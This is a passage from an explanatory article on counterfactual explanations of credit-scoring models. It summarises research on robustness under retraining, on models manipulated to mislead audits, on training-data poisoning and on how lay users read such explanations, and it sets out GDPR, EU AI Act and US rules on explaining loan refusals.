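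On the breast cancer data, though, only 53% of requests to APΔS produced a counterfactual that was valid both before and after retraining. When the network was retrained from new random starting weights, 11% of the counterfactuals stayed valid. APΔS estimates how far a few small updates might move the network's weights, and this estimate was about six times larger for the credit data than for the breast cancer data. Retraining from scratch can move the weights much further, so the guarantee, though correct for the changes it covered, didn't apply here.

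These tests may still be too easy. Each dataset kept the same split throughout, so even the models with extra data learned from the same kind of examples as the original. A lender that retrains its model after a recession could see larger changes. The tests also used only numerical factors and left out how long people take to act.

All these margins make the applicant do extra work to protect herself against changes the lender makes. Wachter and colleagues propose instead that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the lender told her that £40,000 would be enough and she reaches it, the lender would have to approve her even if its new model wouldn't. This seems fairer, because the lender controls when the model changes. Keeping the promise could be expensive after a recession, when there may be good reasons for the new model to refuse her. The lender would therefore probably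 want to put an expiry date on the promise, which would at least tell her how long she can rely on it.

### Models and data arranged to mislead

A company can also build a model that makes counterfactual searches misleading. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) did this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* for searches that follow a gradient towards the decision boundary, including the penalty search and DiCE. Their models appeared fair because the search found changes of similar size for refused people in two groups. When the researchers slightly altered one group's applications (in one illustration, by changing a man's age by half a year), the same search found much smaller changes for that group.

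On loan and violent-crime data, these hidden changes were 2 to 20 times smaller than those the search found without the alteration, and the models were as accurate as normal ones. An auditor who ran the search on the real applications would see equal treatment, while the company could quietly offer the favoured group easier targets.

The deception depends on the search getting stuck in a local minimum. Every counterfactual the auditor sees can be valid, even though much smaller changes would also flip the decision. Slack and colleagues found that starting the search from slightly random points, letting it change fewer factors, or using a simpler model made the explanations more robust. An auditor with access to the whole model could also use an exact solver such as MACE, which can't get stuck in local minima.

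Tampering with the training data can increase the changes people need to flip a model's decision. In *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Sharma and colleagues (2024) added examples that moved the decision boundary away from the people with the unfavourable output, without needing to know the model's internals. They tested this on three datasets with three kinds of model and four counterfactual methods, and the changes became larger in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions used FACE, a counterfactual method that looks for paths through real examples.

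The reported results used additions of 10% for two of the methods, 20% for a third and 40% for FACE, although the paper calls the number of added examples relatively small. A lender should notice so many false loan records, but two standard programs for detecting unusual data couldn't reliably identify them. Larger additions also made the models less accurate, which might reveal the tampering.

Someone can also aim the tampering at one group. When Artelt and colleagues added examples for only one sex or race, the gap between the groups in the size of the change needed to flip a decision grew in 35 of 36 combinations, although this often took more added examples.

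A better search can expose a model built to fool a weak search, but it doesn't help against poisoned training data. Counterfactuals for a model trained on poisoned data are accurate, because people do need larger changes to flip that model's decisions. Rerunning the model can't show that someone tampered with its data. The lender would have to check where its training records came from, or compare the model with one trained on records it trusts.

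### What people conclude from a counterfactual

Even an accurate explanation of a model that wasn't built to mislead can give people wrong ideas about the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this with an invented friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland about nine factors, including a master's degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse.

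One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also received a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary.

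People who saw the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than the other two groups did. But they didn't rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than people who saw only the prediction did. So the counterfactuals seem to have affected what people thought would raise Tom's salary, rather than what they thought high earners have in common. Buying an office plant, for example, would change the system's prediction but wouldn't raise Tom's salary.

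Ratings for a master's degree and for working in a different sector didn't differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because people already thought both affected salary. The effect was small overall, and the first experiment had only about 30 people per group. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people.

In the second experiment, half of the participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause one. Among people who saw counterfactuals, those who read the note recommended the changes less strongly than those who didn't, and about as strongly as people who saw only a prediction. This is encouraging, since a company can add such a note at almost no cost. But the participants saw the note more than once, including just before they answered, so a line of small print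 in a refusal letter might have less effect.

The invented explanations were also unusually suggestive: in every one, having the factor would have led to a higher prediction. Participants were advising an imaginary friend, so Tešić and Hahn didn't test what people do when their own money is at stake. They also didn't test whether counterfactuals helped people predict the system's other outputs. Barocas and colleagues call for research on what people do with these explanations, for example by following refused applicants over time and recording which routes led to approval.

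A note for loan applicants would need different wording from the one about salaries, because income does affect the lender's decision. It should say that meeting the target doesn't show that the applicant can afford the loan.

### What the law requires

European law gives people a right to information about automated decisions, and an Austrian court case tested how much a company has to explain. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She complained under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

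The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided the case in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) adds that the company must describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

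Under the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), telling someone the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result could be one way to make the explanation clear enough. But a single counterfactual may not be enough. Suppose the invented lender has recorded 4 years in work for an applicant who has worked for 6, and would have approved her on an income of £30,000 with the correct figure. If it tells her only that an income of £40,000 would have been enough, she has no reason to check the entry for years, so she can't challenge the mistake. A list of the data the lender used, with the change in each factor that would have flipped the decision, would help her much more.

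Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require counterfactuals, and an accurate counterfactual alone might not explain the system's role if an employee made the final decision.

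According to Barocas and colleagues, American credit law instead requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. A lender can give a reason as vague as "length of employment" without saying whether it was too short or too long. In one method from the official guidance, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors where she falls furthest below it.

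This can point to a different factor from the smallest change. Suppose that people who only just pass the invented lender's test have an average income of £45,000 and 3 years in work:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points of people who just passed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Years in work | 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

Under the guidance, the lender would report her income, since she already has more years in work than most people who just passed. But under a distance function that counts £1,000 and one year as one unit each, the smallest change that would get her approved is two more years in work. Both answers are correct, because income is where she compares badly with successful applicants, even though it isn't the shortest way to an approval under that distance function.

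A principal reason for refusing a loan can also be something the applicant can't change, which a search for recourse would leave out. Barocas and colleagues want the law on refusal notices to require lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. Without that disclosure, an applicant who reads "income" on a notice can't tell whether a raise would get her the loan.
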